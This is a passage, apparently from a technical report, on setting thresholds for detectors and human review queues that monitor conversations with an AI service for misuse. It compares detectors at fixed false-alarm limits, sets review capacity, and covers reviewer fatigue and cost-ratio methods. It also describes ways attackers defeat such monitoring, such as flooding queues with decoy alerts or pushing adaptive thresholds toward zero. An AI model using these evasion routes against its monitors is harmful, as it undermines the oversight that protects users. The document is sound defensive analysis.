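If a detector can distinguish cases but rounding gives them the same score, operators can ask for more decimal places. If the detector is a language model, they can use the probability it assigns to the word "harmful" instead of its final verdict. They can also send tied cases to a second detector.

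Another option is to break ties at random. A monitor that gives 63% of harmless conversations the top score could flag a random 16% of the conversations with that score, which would lower its false-alarm rate to 10%. But it would then catch at most 16% of the harmful ones, and whether a user got flagged would depend on luck.

### Comparing detectors at the same limit

Using the probability of a verdict doesn't always solve the problem, because models that reason before answering tend to be nearly certain either way. This can change which detector looks best. Ovalle, Proud and colleagues (2026), in *Iris Content Guard*, compared their content classifier with seven other models, first by F1 at each model's default setting and then at fixed false-alarm limits. These are some of their results on 1,479 harmful and 1,716 safe requests:

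| Detector | F1 | False alarms at default | Detections, 5% limit | Detections, 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris Content Guard | 88.8% | 11.6% | 78.6% | 88.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 88.5% | 8.6% | 46.6% | 87.3% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 87.7% | 11.1% | 51.2% | 80.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 86.1% | 7.7% | 66.1% | 84.4% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B | 76.5% | 4.8% | 66.1% | 74.9% |

DeepSeek's F1 score is almost equal to Iris Content Guard's and 12 points higher than GPT-OSS-Safeguard's. But when at most 5% of safe requests may be flagged, DeepSeek catches only 46.6% of harmful requests, while GPT-OSS-Safeguard catches 66.1%. DeepSeek flags 8.6% of safe requests by default, and to get below 5%, its threshold has to move into the cluster of scores near 1, which also contains many of the harmful requests. GPT-OSS-Safeguard already meets the limit at its default setting, so the limit reduces its detection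 rate much less.

At a 10% limit, DeepSeek is ahead again by 12 points. Operators therefore need to compare detectors at the limit they will use. Even 5% is far too loose for the worked example, and this test couldn't show which detector is better at 0.1%, because that limit would allow only one false alarm among the 1,716 safe requests.

Nearly half of the requests in this test were harmful, so the F1 scores would also be far lower on real traffic, where harmful requests are much rarer. Pramod and colleagues leave F1 out of their benchmark because it depends on the base rate, and instead report the detection rate at a fixed limit on false alarms.

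### One limit for everyone or one for each group

An overall limit on false alarms can hide a much higher rate in a small group. Suppose again that 1% of the harmless conversations in the worked example, about 10,000 a day, are about security. B raises 1,000 false alarms a day, an overall rate of 0.1%. If half of them fall on security conversations, 5% of those conversations trigger an alarm, compared with 0.05% of the others.

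Gao found a similar pattern on a small scale. At the 5% limit, the text-based detector had an overall false-alarm rate of 2.7% in the planted-instruction test. Its two false alarms both came from tasks in the messaging app Slack, where the rate was 14%.

Operators can prevent this by setting a separate limit for each group, but they will usually catch less misuse. A limit of 0.1% on security conversations would allow only ten false alarms a day, so the threshold for those conversations would have to rise. If attackers mostly ask about security, the detector would become less sensitive where most of the misuse is.

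The conflict follows from the Neyman–Pearson argument. To catch the most misuse for a given total number of false alarms, thresholds should be set so that one more detection would add the same number of false alarms in every group. In practice, this means using the same probability cut-off everywhere, and groups with more misuse then usually have higher false-alarm rates. Equal false-alarm rates are fairer to innocent security professionals, but one more detection then adds more false alarms in some groups than in others. Which matters more depends on what happens after an alarm, because unequal rates are easier to defend if an alarm leads to a quick review than if it closes an account.

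Steland worries about the opposite error, missing cases in small groups. In medical screening, patients at high risk may be a small minority, and a shared threshold can work poorly for them because they hardly affect the overall rates. His rule makes the share of harmless cases that raise no alarm proportional to the size of the group, so smaller groups get lower thresholds while the overall false-alarm rate stays the same. He reports that the rule improved on a constant threshold in diabetes data, where body mass index defined the high-risk group.

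However, the simplest version of the rule can flag far too many harmless people in a small group. With an overall false-alarm limit of 5% and a group that makes up 3% of cases, it would flag 97% of the harmless people in that group and about 2% of everyone else. Steland also describes a milder version, and a method that starts from a target detection rate for each group. That method is safer if operators know enough about the harmful cases to use it, because it bases the lower threshold on a group's risk instead of its size.

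Each separate limit also requires its own clean sample. The operators would need 2,995 harmless security conversations to certify a 0.1% limit for that group. If they drew conversations at random, they would have to check about 300,000 to find that many. If they certified each of 20 groups at 95% confidence and set every threshold as low as the rule allows, about one group would exceed its limit on average. They would need 5,989 harmless conversations from each group to be 95% confident about all 20 at once. For a group with fewer, they would have to loosen the limit or use a shared threshold with a similar group.

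## Setting the threshold by how many alerts people can review

In many organisations, a person has to review each alarm before anyone acts on it, and the number of reviewers is limited. Suppose the operators in the worked example can review 500 conversations a day. At Morin and Moore's pace of 8.5 alerts an hour, one analyst can review 68 in an eight-hour day, so reviewing 500 takes seven or eight analysts.

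At threshold C, reviewers use 180 of their 500 reviews and find 80 cases of misuse. Another 960 conversations score between C and B, and 60 of them are misuse. The remaining 320 reviews cover a third of these conversations, so reviewers would find about 20 more cases by picking at random, or 100 in total.

Simply moving the threshold to B makes things worse. B raises 1,140 alarms, and reviewers who read 500 of them at random find only about 61 cases, fewer than they find with 180 reviews at C. If they read 500 random alarms at A, they would find about nine. Reviewing alarms in order of arrival is just as bad, because a conversation's arrival time is unrelated to its risk.

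The loss comes from the order in which people read the alarms. If the reviewers at B always took the highest score first, they would read everything above C and then the most suspicious of the rest, and would find at least 100 cases. With a ranked queue, the number of alarms people can review determines the effective threshold, and the official one hardly matters as long as it is low enough. *After the Breach* (2024) examined 11 research systems for analysing security incidents and found that only five rank their alerts and only one accounts for analysts' time.

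*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey, defines the uninvestigated rate as the share of alerts on which nobody reaches a decision. With 500 reviews a day, this rate is 56% at B and 95% at A. A high rate is much less alarming if the unread alerts are the least suspicious ones than if reviewers pick alerts at random.

### What one more review is worth

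The value of an extra review depends on the precision of the next alerts in the ranking. Between C and B that is 60 out of 960, or 6.25%, so it takes 16 more reviews to find one more case. B's overall precision of 12.3% would suggest eight, because it includes the easy cases that the reviewers have already found. At Morin and Moore's $9.89 per review, the costs are:

| Scores | Alerts a day | Misuse among them | Reviews per detection | Cost per detection |
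|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above D | 40 | 30 | 1.3 | $13 |
| D to C | 140 | 50 | 2.8 | $28 |
| C to B | 960 | 60 | 16 | $158 |
| B to A | 9,040 | 40 | 226 | $2,235 |

One more analyst would find about four more cases a day for $673. Hiring is worthwhile if

precision of the next alerts × harm prevented per detection > cost of a review.

If catching a case prevents $1,000 of harm, the next review prevents $62.50 of harm on average and costs $9.89, so the operators should hire more analysts. They would need nine or ten more to read everything above B. Somewhere below B, the chance of misuse falls to about 1%, and further reviews cost more than the harm they prevent. The cost formula gives the same cut-off, so a shortage of reviewers justifies departing from it only until the operators can hire.

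If catching a case prevents only $100 of harm, the 320 reviews below C cost about $3,165 a day and prevent $2,000 of harm. The operators should then raise the threshold to C, provided the analysts have more valuable work to do. If the analysts would otherwise be idle, the company pays their wages either way, so it may as well have them review these alerts.

Morin and Moore did this calculation for electricity companies. For Dallas, they recommended three analysts if the annual chance of an attack was 75% or more, two if it was 25% to 50%, and one if it was 10% or less. Because companies hire whole analysts, a small change in the estimated risk often leaves the recommended number the same, but occasionally adds a full salary.

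### Fixed, ranked and adaptive thresholds

A fixed threshold that produces 500 alerts on an average day produces 1,000 when traffic doubles, and leaves reviewers idle on a quiet Sunday. Operators can instead wait until the end of the day and review the 500 highest scores, or adjust the threshold as traffic changes.

| Method | Alerts when traffic doubles | Delay before review can start | Main weakness |
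|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | 1,000 | None | Too many alerts on busy days and too few on quiet ones |
| Daily top 500 | 500 | Up to a day | Harm can happen before anyone looks |
| Adaptive threshold | About 500 | None | Someone who sends enough traffic can raise the threshold |

The daily list makes the best use of the reviews and suits slow decisions, such as whether to close an account. But whether a user's conversation gets reviewed depends on what everyone else did that day, and on a day with little misuse the list fills with harmless conversations.

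Bridges, Jamieson and Reed (2017), in *Setting the threshold for high throughput detectors*, gave an early version of the adaptive approach. Like conformal prediction, it uses p-values, but it calculates them from a model of normal traffic instead of a clean sample. If the model is right, a cut-off of 1% flags at most 1% of events, so an operator who wants a certain number of alerts can set

p-value cut-off = alerts wanted per minute / events arriving per minute.

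The rule works for any number of different detectors, because a p-value means the same thing in each. Bridges and colleagues tested it on simulated network traffic with 2,492 detectors, two for each internal address. The detectors kept updating their models as data arrived and produced about 1.57 million scores in 337 minutes, or 4,646 a minute. A target of one alert a minute therefore requires a cut-off of about 0.0002. A fixed cut-off at that level gave 0.64 alerts a minute, and one recalculated every minute gave 0.43. The conventional cut-offs of 0.003 and 0.02 gave about 14 and 50 alerts a minute, far more than the analysts could have read.

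The rule limits only the average number of alerts. When the simulated attacker began scanning the network, the adaptive system raised nearly 50 alerts at once. Analysts would probably want to see those alerts, since the attack triggered them.

The adaptive cut-off caught about half as much of the attack traffic as the fixed one, and its precision was 32% instead of 86%. Traffic had nearly doubled during the attack, which tightened the cut-off. Bridges and colleagues attribute this to how they merged the attack data with the background data, but a real attack that generates heavy traffic could have the same effect. They also warn that an attacker could send extra traffic to push the cut-off towards zero, and suggest adding a separate detector for traffic volume.

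The method fails if the model of normal traffic is wrong. On real data from a small office building, a threshold that should have produced two alerts produced more than 60. Operators can detect this failure because they know how many alerts to expect. They also need a lower bound on the threshold if they have promised users a certain false-alarm rate, because an adaptive threshold would otherwise push false alarms above that rate on quiet days.

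Later work takes into account how many alerts are already waiting for review. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, study social networks, where posts far outnumber reviewers. Facebook reported 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or four million posts a month per reviewer. Their rule estimates how much harm a review would prevent, given how uncertain the algorithm is about the post and how long people will keep seeing it. It sends the post to a reviewer only if the weighted estimate exceeds the number of similar posts already waiting. A post with a weighted estimate of 30 is sent for review when 20 similar posts are waiting, but not when 40 are.

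The rule lowers the threshold in quiet hours and raises it in busy ones, without needing a traffic forecast. Lykouris and Weng prove that its excess loss, compared with an idealised benchmark, grows no faster than the square root of the time a post stays in view. If the platform relies only on the algorithm or only on people, the loss can grow in proportion to that time. The evidence for the rule so far is a proof and simulations, both of which assume that reviewers never make mistakes.

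### Backlogs and floods

Matching the number of alerts exactly to the number of reviews leaves no room for bad luck. Shah, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Two Can Play That Game*, describe a security centre where 1,919 alerts arrived in an average hour and analysts could inspect 1,920. For random arrivals and a constant inspection time, queueing theory gives the average number of alerts waiting as

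ρ² / (2(1 − ρ)),

where ρ is the arrival rate divided by the inspection rate. Here ρ is 0.9995, and the average queue is about 960 alerts, or half an hour of work. With 10% more capacity, it would be about five.

Recovering from a backlog is the bigger problem. If all the analysts stopped for an hour, 1,919 alerts would pile up, and with one spare inspection an hour the centre would need 80 days to clear them. It therefore kept a reserve of up to ten extra analysts, who could together do 2,400 more inspections an hour, up to 28,800 every two weeks. The centre considered an average wait of more than four hours unacceptable.

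If the operators in the worked example can review 500 alerts a day, they should likewise aim for perhaps 450. The 50 reviews they give up would have found about three cases, and on quiet days the reviewers can read further down the ranking.

An attacker can also create a backlog deliberately by triggering harmless alarms to keep analysts away from the real one. *RADAMS* (2021) calls this an informational denial-of-service attack. Shah and colleagues trained a simulated attacker to use this tactic against an algorithm that decided when to call in the reserve. The algorithm remained effective as long as the attacker could send fewer extra alerts than the reserve could inspect.

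The researchers then found a weakness in how the algorithm called in reserve analysts, who had to be called in for blocks of at least 15 minutes, enough for 60 inspections. An attacker could add just a few alerts to make the algorithm use a whole block on them, repeat this until the reserve ran out, and then flood the queue at will. The researchers retrained the algorithm against this attack and found no other that succeeded, although a human attacker might think of something the simulation didn't allow.

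Suppose someone sends the worked example's service 2,000 decoy conversations that score above C. If the reviewers read 500 of the resulting 2,180 alerts at random, they find about 18 cases of misuse instead of 100. Ranking alerts by score helps only if the decoys score lower than real misuse. Grouping alerts by account is a better defence, because 2,000 decoys from one account then take up only one place in the queue. The attacker would need many accounts to fill it.

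### Two thresholds

Some designs use two thresholds. Cases below the lower one pass, cases above the upper one trigger an automatic action, and cases in between go to a stronger model or a person.

In the worked example, an upper threshold saves little human work. If the service automatically blocked everything above D, reviewers could check 40 more alerts further down the ranking, where they would find two or three more cases. But ten harmless users a day would lose access without anyone checking.

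Sending the middle to a stronger model could help much more. Suppose it reads all 10,180 conversations above A, about 1% of the traffic, and passes on 80% of the misuse and 2% of the harmless conversations. Reviewers would then get 344 conversations, including 200 false alarms. They could read them all with time to spare, and would find 144 cases of misuse instead of 100.

The 2% is hard to achieve for these conversations, however. In tests by Kramár and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 14% of harmless security questions. At that rate, reviewers would receive about 1,400 false alarms every day, nearly three times what they can read.

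In the pairing that beat both the probe and Flash alone, the probe decided the clear cases and passed the uncertain ones, about 8% of the total, to Flash. Kramár and colleagues also report that a pair did better than Flash alone at about one fiftieth of its cost. The 8% and one-fiftieth figures probably describe different settings, since running Flash on 8% of prompts would cost about a twelfth as much as running it on all of them, if those prompts were of average length.

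The lower cost is easy to believe, because the probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language model. The lower error is much less certain, because the confidence intervals of most settings overlap. Passing more cases to Flash eventually increased the error, presumably because Flash's wrong answers replaced correct ones from the probe. Pairing the probe with Gemini 2.5 Pro, the more expensive model, worked less well than pairing it with Flash at every level of cost.

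If people review the cases in the middle of the probability range, the operators have to decide where that middle starts and ends. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (Muric and Minton, 2026) starts from a fixed number of reviews. If a case has probability p of being harmful, the best automatic decision about it is wrong with probability min(p, 1 − p). A review removes that error, so it is worth most at p = 0.5, and the reviewers should take the cases nearest to 0.5.

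This result holds if the probabilities are accurate, both errors cost the same, reviewers are always right and every review takes equally long. It also requires the system to act automatically on unreviewed cases above 0.5. (The formal objective in the paper counts only true positives, which the system could maximise by flagging everything. The result about 0.5 comes from a separate remark about accuracy.)

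With unequal costs, the value of a review becomes

min(p·M, (1 − p)·F),

where M is the cost of a miss, as before, and F is the cost of acting automatically on a harmless case. This is highest at F / (F + M), the usual probability cut-off. At a cost ratio of 100, reviewing a case with a 1% chance of being harmful is worth about one false alarm, and reviewing one with a 50% chance is worth half of that. The band of cases to review is therefore lopsided. A case at 0.5% has the same value as one at 50%.

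If the service acts only after a person reviews a case, unreviewed cases pass whatever their score. A review is then worth p·M, so reviewers should start with the highest scores, as in the 500-review example. If an operator instead sent them the cases nearest 0.5, the most blatant misuse would get through.

Muric and Minton found that each additional review helps less than the one before. In a simulation with 10,000 cases, reviewing 20% of them gave an F1 score of about 0.93. They report an F1 above 0.985 for a real system that matches duplicate records, with fewer than 3% of cases reviewed. They had no correct answers for those records, so they calculated the score from the system's own probabilities, and its accuracy depends on how accurate those probabilities are.

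### Reviewers miss things too

Real reviewers miss some of the misuse they read, although we have so far assumed that they recognise all of it. They seem to miss a larger share when harmful cases are rare. The number of harmful cases caught is the number reviewed times the share that reviewers recognise, and the threshold affects both.

People miss more targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. When Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues cut the share of simulated baggage scans that contained a target from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

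In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) tested whether radiologists miss more cancers when cancer is rare. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of 14 radiologists at a hospital. With these included, about 1% of cases had cancer, and the radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 mammograms in a laboratory session, where half had cancer, and missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that had been missed in the hospital.

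This is unusually good evidence because the readers were experts doing their real job. But the two settings differed in more than rarity, since the radiologists in the laboratory knew they were in a study. Evans and colleagues argue that this should have made them less careful because no patient depended on the answer, though people also try harder when they know someone is testing them.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people were about as good at telling them from non-targets, but they demanded much more evidence before reporting one. This shift averaged 1.8 standard deviations and was no smaller for professionals than for novices. When operators lower a detector's threshold, a smaller share of the alerts are real, so reviewers in effect raise their own threshold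 for reporting one.

The true effect is probably smaller than that average. Small studies reported larger shifts than big ones, which often means that weak results went unpublished, and Caruso and colleagues could get data for fewer than half of the eligible comparisons. The shift was also larger when people learned after each answer whether they were right, and alert reviewers seldom get that feedback. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) offers a different explanation, based on an experiment with 60 people. If that explanation is right, shorter work shifts may help more than telling reviewers to be less cautious.

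How rare misuse is for reviewers depends on which conversations are in their queue. In the worked example, misuse makes up 0.02% of traffic but 20% of the 500 conversations that reviewers read in ranked order. At A, it would make up 1.8% of the queue, close to the prevalence at which the radiologists missed 30%.

### Alarm fatigue in security teams and hospitals

Security alerts have had less testing. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) compared two groups of volunteers, 51 people in total, many of them students. Each person judged 50 simulated alerts about logins from two distant cities. The share of false alerts was 50% for one group and 86% for the other.

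| Median result | 50% of alerts false | 86% of alerts false |
|---|---|---|
| Real attacks recognised | 83% | 86% |
| Share of escalated alerts that were real | 80% | 33% |
| Time for the whole task | 13.4 minutes | 18.8 minutes |

The difference in recognised attacks was not statistically significant. Most of the fall in precision occurred because the second group saw seven real attacks instead of 25. If it had judged each kind of alert exactly as the first group did, its precision would still have dropped to about 39%.

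The extra time matters more to an operator. Each alert took 37% longer on average, perhaps because people who had seen few real attacks were less sure what one looked like. If the reviewers in the worked example slowed down that much, they would review about 365 conversations a day instead of 500 and find about eight fewer cases. But the alerts that took 37% longer were short, at about 20 seconds each, so the slowdown may differ for a seven-minute review.

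The same paper describes an earlier study by Sawyer and Hancock, in which people became worse at spotting malicious emails only when 99% of the emails were harmless. Together, the studies suggest that reviewers cope when 86% of alerts are false and start to miss more real ones somewhere between 86% and 99%, but this is a guess from two small experiments.

Hospitals have long had too many alarms. *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* cites research in which 86% to 99.5% of patient monitor alarms were false, and intensive care nurses had to respond to 150 to 400 alarms per patient per day. Some nurses ignored alarms or turned them off. The US Food and Drug Administration reported 566 alarm-related deaths, according to *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings*.

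The figures vary widely, partly because researchers count different things. *Coping strategies of intensive care units nurses in alarm management* cites a study that recorded more than 900 alarms per patient per day, of which 71% were valid and only 15% were false. A valid alarm can still be useless to a nurse if the patient's oxygen level recovers within seconds.

These numbers show that alarm fatigue is common and can be deadly. We can't tell from them how many deaths a higher threshold would have prevented, because it would also have silenced some real alarms. Monitors also interrupt nurses during other work, unlike a queue of alerts on a screen.

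### Can a lower threshold catch less?

B can find fewer cases than C when there are too few reviewers and they don't read the alerts in ranked order. With 500 alerts reviewed at random, this happens even if the reviewers make no mistakes.

There is weaker evidence that tired or inattentive reviewers could have the same effect on their own. Suppose the operators hire enough people to read every alert, and these people miss 12% of the misuse at C and 30% at A, like the radiologists. They would catch about 70 cases a day at C and 126 at A. To catch fewer cases at A than at C, they would have to miss more than 60% of the misuse at A. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* mentions miss rates as high as 95% for airport baggage screeners, but not how many weapons the same screeners would have caught if weapons were common. None of these experiments lowered the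 threshold of a working detector and counted what people finally caught.

Most attempts to counter the low-prevalence effect have failed. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven, including slowing responses and having people search in pairs. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only a burst of frequent targets with feedback helped, and it also increased false alarms.

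Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had more success with a similar idea. They asked 102 students to look for a letter T among Ls, with a T in 10% of the displays. When they added 50 displays that all contained a T, with feedback after each, to 250 ordinary ones, the students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays, and false alarms stayed rare. Airports already do something similar when they insert fake weapons into X-ray images of luggage, mainly to train and monitor staff.

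In another experiment with two kinds of target, the benefit depended on how often the inserted targets matched the real one. Planting only obvious malware requests would therefore probably not make a company's reviewers better at noticing fraud. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each scan. But double reading halves capacity, so in the worked example it would leave 250 reviews and about 84 detections at best, down from 100. To make up for that, two readers would have to recognise at least 19% more of the misuse they read than one reader would.

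Planted cases lose far fewer detections. If they took up 25 of the 500 daily reviews, reviewers would skip the 25 lowest-ranked conversations they would otherwise have read, and lose one or two detections. The planted cases would make up for that loss if they led reviewers to recognise two more of the roughly 98 real cases left in the queue.

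## Choosing when the costs are unknown or disputed

People who can't agree on a cost ratio can often still agree on a threshold, because the best threshold changes at only a few ratios. They can check this in five steps:

1. Decide what an alarm will trigger, and ask everyone involved for the lowest and highest cost ratio they would defend for that action.
2. Count the false alarms and misses at each candidate threshold.
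3. Work out the switching ratios, at which the best threshold changes.
4. See whether any switching ratio lies within the range that people gave.
5. If none does, use the threshold that is best for the whole range. Otherwise, find out on which side of the switching ratio the true ratio lies, or choose a threshold that does reasonably well on both sides.

In the worked example, the switching ratios are the exchange rates between neighbouring candidates.

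| Cost ratio | Best of the four thresholds |
|---|---|
| Below 1.8 | D |
| 1.8 to 15 | C |
| 15 to 225 | B |
| Above 225 | A |

(At the extremes, the operators need no detector. Flagging nothing costs less than D below a ratio of about 0.3, and flagging everything costs less than A above about 49,500.)

Two managers can disagree about the costs and still choose the same threshold. If one thinks a miss is as bad as 20 false alarms and the other says 200, B is best for both. Managers who say 200 and 250 need different thresholds because the switching ratio lies between their estimates. Their disagreement matters little, however, because the two thresholds cost the same at the switching ratio and almost the same near it. At a ratio of 250, A costs 15,000 a day and B costs 16,000.

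The switching ratios are estimates too. If the operators have 20 confirmed cases of misuse, of which A catches 18 and B catches 14, the figure of 225 depends on a difference of four cases. It would be 300 if A caught one fewer and 180 if A caught one more. The ratios also depend on the base rate. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* proposes averaging a detector's performance over a bounded range of base rates when the true rate is unknown. If there might be 100 to 400 cases of misuse a day in the example, B is certain to be best only for cost ratios between 30 and about 112.

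### A ratio anywhere from 10 to 1,000

Choosing a threshold is hard when the range of possible cost ratios includes several switching ratios. Between 10 and 1,000, for example, C is best at the low end, B in the middle and A at the high end. Operators who must pick one threshold can compare the regret of each, which is how much more it costs than the best available threshold at the true ratio. They can also divide the two costs instead of subtracting them.

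| Threshold | Cost at a ratio of 10 | Cost at a ratio of 1,000 | Largest regret | Largest cost relative to the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10,200 | 30,000 | 8,900 | 7.8 times |
| B | 1,600 | 61,000 | 31,000 | 2.0 times |
| C | 1,300 | 120,100 | 90,100 | 4.0 times |
| D | 1,710 | 170,010 | 140,010 | 5.7 times |

Minimising the largest regret selects A, and minimising the largest relative cost selects B. Both measures always reach their maximum at one end of the range of ratios, so it is enough to check the two ends.

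The two criteria disagree because the table measures costs in units of one false alarm. A miss costs 10 units at the low end of the range and 1,000 at the high end, so a wrong choice can add far more units of cost at the high end, where A is best. Relative cost removes this difference in scale. At the low end, A costs nearly eight times as much as C.

Absolute regret also depends on the unit. If the operators count in misses instead of false alarms, A's largest regret is 890 misses and B's is 31, so the same criterion now selects B. They should therefore count in whichever error has a known cost. If every false alarm is a $10 review and only the harm from a miss is uncertain, B could cost $310,000 a day more than the best threshold and A at most $89,000 more, which is a good argument for A. A bank that knows the cost of a missed fraud, but not the cost of annoying a customer with a false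 alarm, should count in misses.

Relative cost gives the same answer in either unit, but it counts an increase from 1,300 to 2,600 the same as an increase from 30,000 to 60,000. This is reasonable if nobody knows the value of either error, but hard to defend if the figures are dollars that the same company has to pay.

Both criteria are also sensitive to the ends of the range. With a low end of 10, absolute regret selects A if the high end is above about 450 and B if it is lower, so someone who wants more alarms can get them by naming a more extreme worst case. With the same low end, relative cost selects B however high the range goes, because B never costs more than three times as much as A. But if the high end is 1,000 and the low end is above 78, relative cost also selects A.

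Another drawback of A is that it costs more than having no detector when the ratio is below about 56, while B is worth having at any ratio above about 7. B is the safer choice for this range unless the operators know that false alarms cost little.

### Averaging over the range

If some ratios of miss cost to false-alarm cost are more likely than others, operators can choose the threshold with the lowest average cost, weighted by those likelihoods. When the cost of a false alarm is fixed, the cost of each threshold rises linearly with the cost of a miss, so only the average ratio matters. Treating every ratio between 10 and 1,000 as equally likely is not neutral, because the result depends on which quantity is spread evenly and which cost is fixed.

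| Spread evenly | Held fixed | Equivalent single ratio | Best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ratio | Cost of a false alarm | 505 | A |
| The logarithm of the ratio | Cost of a false alarm | 215 | B |
| The logarithm of the ratio | Cost of a miss | 47 | B |
| The probability cut-off, from 0.1% to 9.1% | Sum of the two costs | 21 | B |

Millard, Sperrin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models*, warn about this problem in medicine, where researchers sometimes combine results from several cut-offs. One common measure fixes the cost of a miss, and another fixes the sum of the costs of a miss and a false alarm. The two measures always agree on which model is better at a single cut-off, but can disagree when averaged over several. In prostate screening, neither assumption may hold. Older men lose fewer years of life from a missed cancer and have more complications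 from a biopsy, so both costs change with age, and not necessarily by the same amount.

Flores and colleagues treat every cut-off between two limits as equally likely, with the limits set to the lowest and highest values that experts consider plausible. Their method adapts the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless). They replace every probability outside the limits with the nearest limit, calculate the score, and subtract the score a perfect detector would get with the same limits. Experts therefore only have to name two limits instead of a whole probability distribution.

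Flores and colleagues applied this to breast cancer prevention, where doctors offer the drug tamoxifen to women whose risk is above a threshold. Authorities have set that threshold within a narrow range, at 1.66%, 2% and 3%, which correspond to cost ratios of about 59, 49 and 32. The study compared four prediction models, one of them adjusted during training for a 2% threshold. Over all cut-offs, the adjusted model had the worst Brier score, 0.0415 against 0.0263 for the others. Over cut-offs between 1.66% and 3%, however, its average loss was 18% lower than theirs. A hospital that compared the models by their ordinary Brier scores would therefore have rejected the best one for this decision.

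### Thresholds that are never best

When comparing many detectors and thresholds, it helps to discard the ones that could never be best. In *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, Provost and Fawcett do this by plotting every operating point on one ROC chart and stretching an imaginary string over the top of them, from the corner where nothing triggers an alarm to the corner where everything does. The string forms the ROC convex hull and touches only the points that are best for some combination of costs and base rate.

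The slope of the line between two neighbouring points gives the switching ratio, which in the worked example is 4,999 divided by the slope. The slopes fall at every step, from about 2,777 between D and C to 22 between B and A, so all four thresholds are on the hull.

Suppose a second detector, E, raises 8,000 false alarms a day and makes 170 detections. E is never the best choice, even though it raises fewer false alarms than A and makes more detections than B, because it beats B only at ratios above 233 and beats A only at ratios below 200. On the chart, E lies just under the line from B to A.

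Provost and Fawcett would discard E. They recommend keeping every detector on the hull and choosing among them once the costs are known, which makes sense in fraud detection because levels of fraud change from month to month. Discarding E is a mistake, however, if the operators have to commit to one threshold while the ratio could still be anywhere from 10 to 1,000. E's largest regret is 8,000, which is lower than A's 8,900. (Using A for a random 78% of conversations and B for the rest would reduce it to about 7,000, but then luck would decide whether some users got flagged.)

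### Cost curves and decision curves

The hull shows which threshold is best but not by how much. Cost curves, which Drummond and Holte developed, show this directly. The horizontal axis is the share of the total weight that belongs to harmful cases:

x = b·M / (b·M + (1 − b)·F).

Each threshold becomes a straight line with height

x·(1 − d) + (1 − x)·f,

which is its cost as a fraction of the cost of getting every case wrong. The line starts at the false-alarm rate on the left and ends at the miss rate on the right. At each x, the lowest line belongs to the best threshold, and the gap between two lines is the saving from choosing the lower one.

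In the worked example, A's line rises from 0.01 to 0.10 and B's from 0.001 to 0.30. They cross at x = 0.043, which corresponds to a cost ratio of 225. At a ratio of 1,000, x is 0.167, where A's line is at 0.025 and B's is at 0.051. All the switching ratios lie in the leftmost twentieth of the chart, so operators who monitor rare events should stretch that part of the x-axis.

Drummond and Holte use a dataset of Japanese credit applications to show how a single test can fail to reveal differences between models. They compare a decision tree with a much simpler model that uses only one rule, and treat both kinds of error as equally costly. The two models have the same error rate when 44.5% of applications are positive, which is also the share in the dataset, so a test on that dataset would show a tie. However, the tree makes fewer errors when positive cases are rarer, and the one-rule model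 makes fewer when they are more common.

Doctors more often use decision curves, which Vickers and Elkin introduced in 2006. These show the net benefit of a detector, which Millard and colleagues define as

net benefit = detections / n − (t / (1 − t)) × false alarms / n,

where n is the number of cases and t is the probability cut-off. If correct decisions cost nothing, t / (1 − t) is 1 divided by the cost ratio. At a ratio of 100, then, 100 false alarms cancel out one detection. For the million conversations in the worked example, the daily net benefit in detections is:

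| Cost ratio | Cut-off | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.1% | −820 | 40 | 70 | 29 |
| 100 | 1.0% | 80 | 130 | 79 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 170 | 139 | 80 | 30 |

Using no detector has a net benefit of zero, so a negative number means the detector does more harm than good. This makes A's weakness at low ratios obvious. The other charts contain the same information, but a manager can understand "worth 130 detections a day" without knowing what a slope or a normalised cost is.

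In the table, each threshold stays fixed as the ratio changes. A published decision curve normally moves the threshold to t whenever the ratio changes, as if the probabilities were accurate. Millard and colleagues therefore suggest adding a second curve that shows the highest net benefit any threshold could achieve. The gap between the two curves shows how much recalibration could gain at each value of t.

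### The dispute over AUROC

Researchers who compare dozens of detectors usually want one number for each, and they often use the AUROC. Hand (2009) argued in *Measuring classifier performance* that this comparison is incoherent because the AUROC weights costs differently for each detector.

His argument starts from the fact that each detector has a best threshold for each cost ratio. A random choice of threshold therefore corresponds to a random choice of cost ratio. If the thresholds come from the detector's own scores for all cases, and the costs of the two errors add up to 1, the average cost is

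2·b·(1 − b)·(1 − AUROC).

Ranking detectors by AUROC is therefore the same as ranking them by this average cost. But different detectors produce different scores, so the average weights the cost ratios differently for each one, even though how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm can't depend on the detector. In Hand's example, two detectors both have an AUROC of 0.75, but the case where both errors cost the same gets about 70% of the weight for one detector and none for the other.

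Hand proposed the H-measure, which uses the same weights for every detector. Let c be the usual probability cut-off, F / (F + M), and w(c) the weight on each value of c. Write L(c) for the lowest cost that any threshold of the detector achieves, and L₀(c) for the cost of flagging everything or flagging nothing, whichever is cheaper. Then

H = 1 − ∫ L(c)·w(c) dc / ∫ L₀(c)·w(c) dc.

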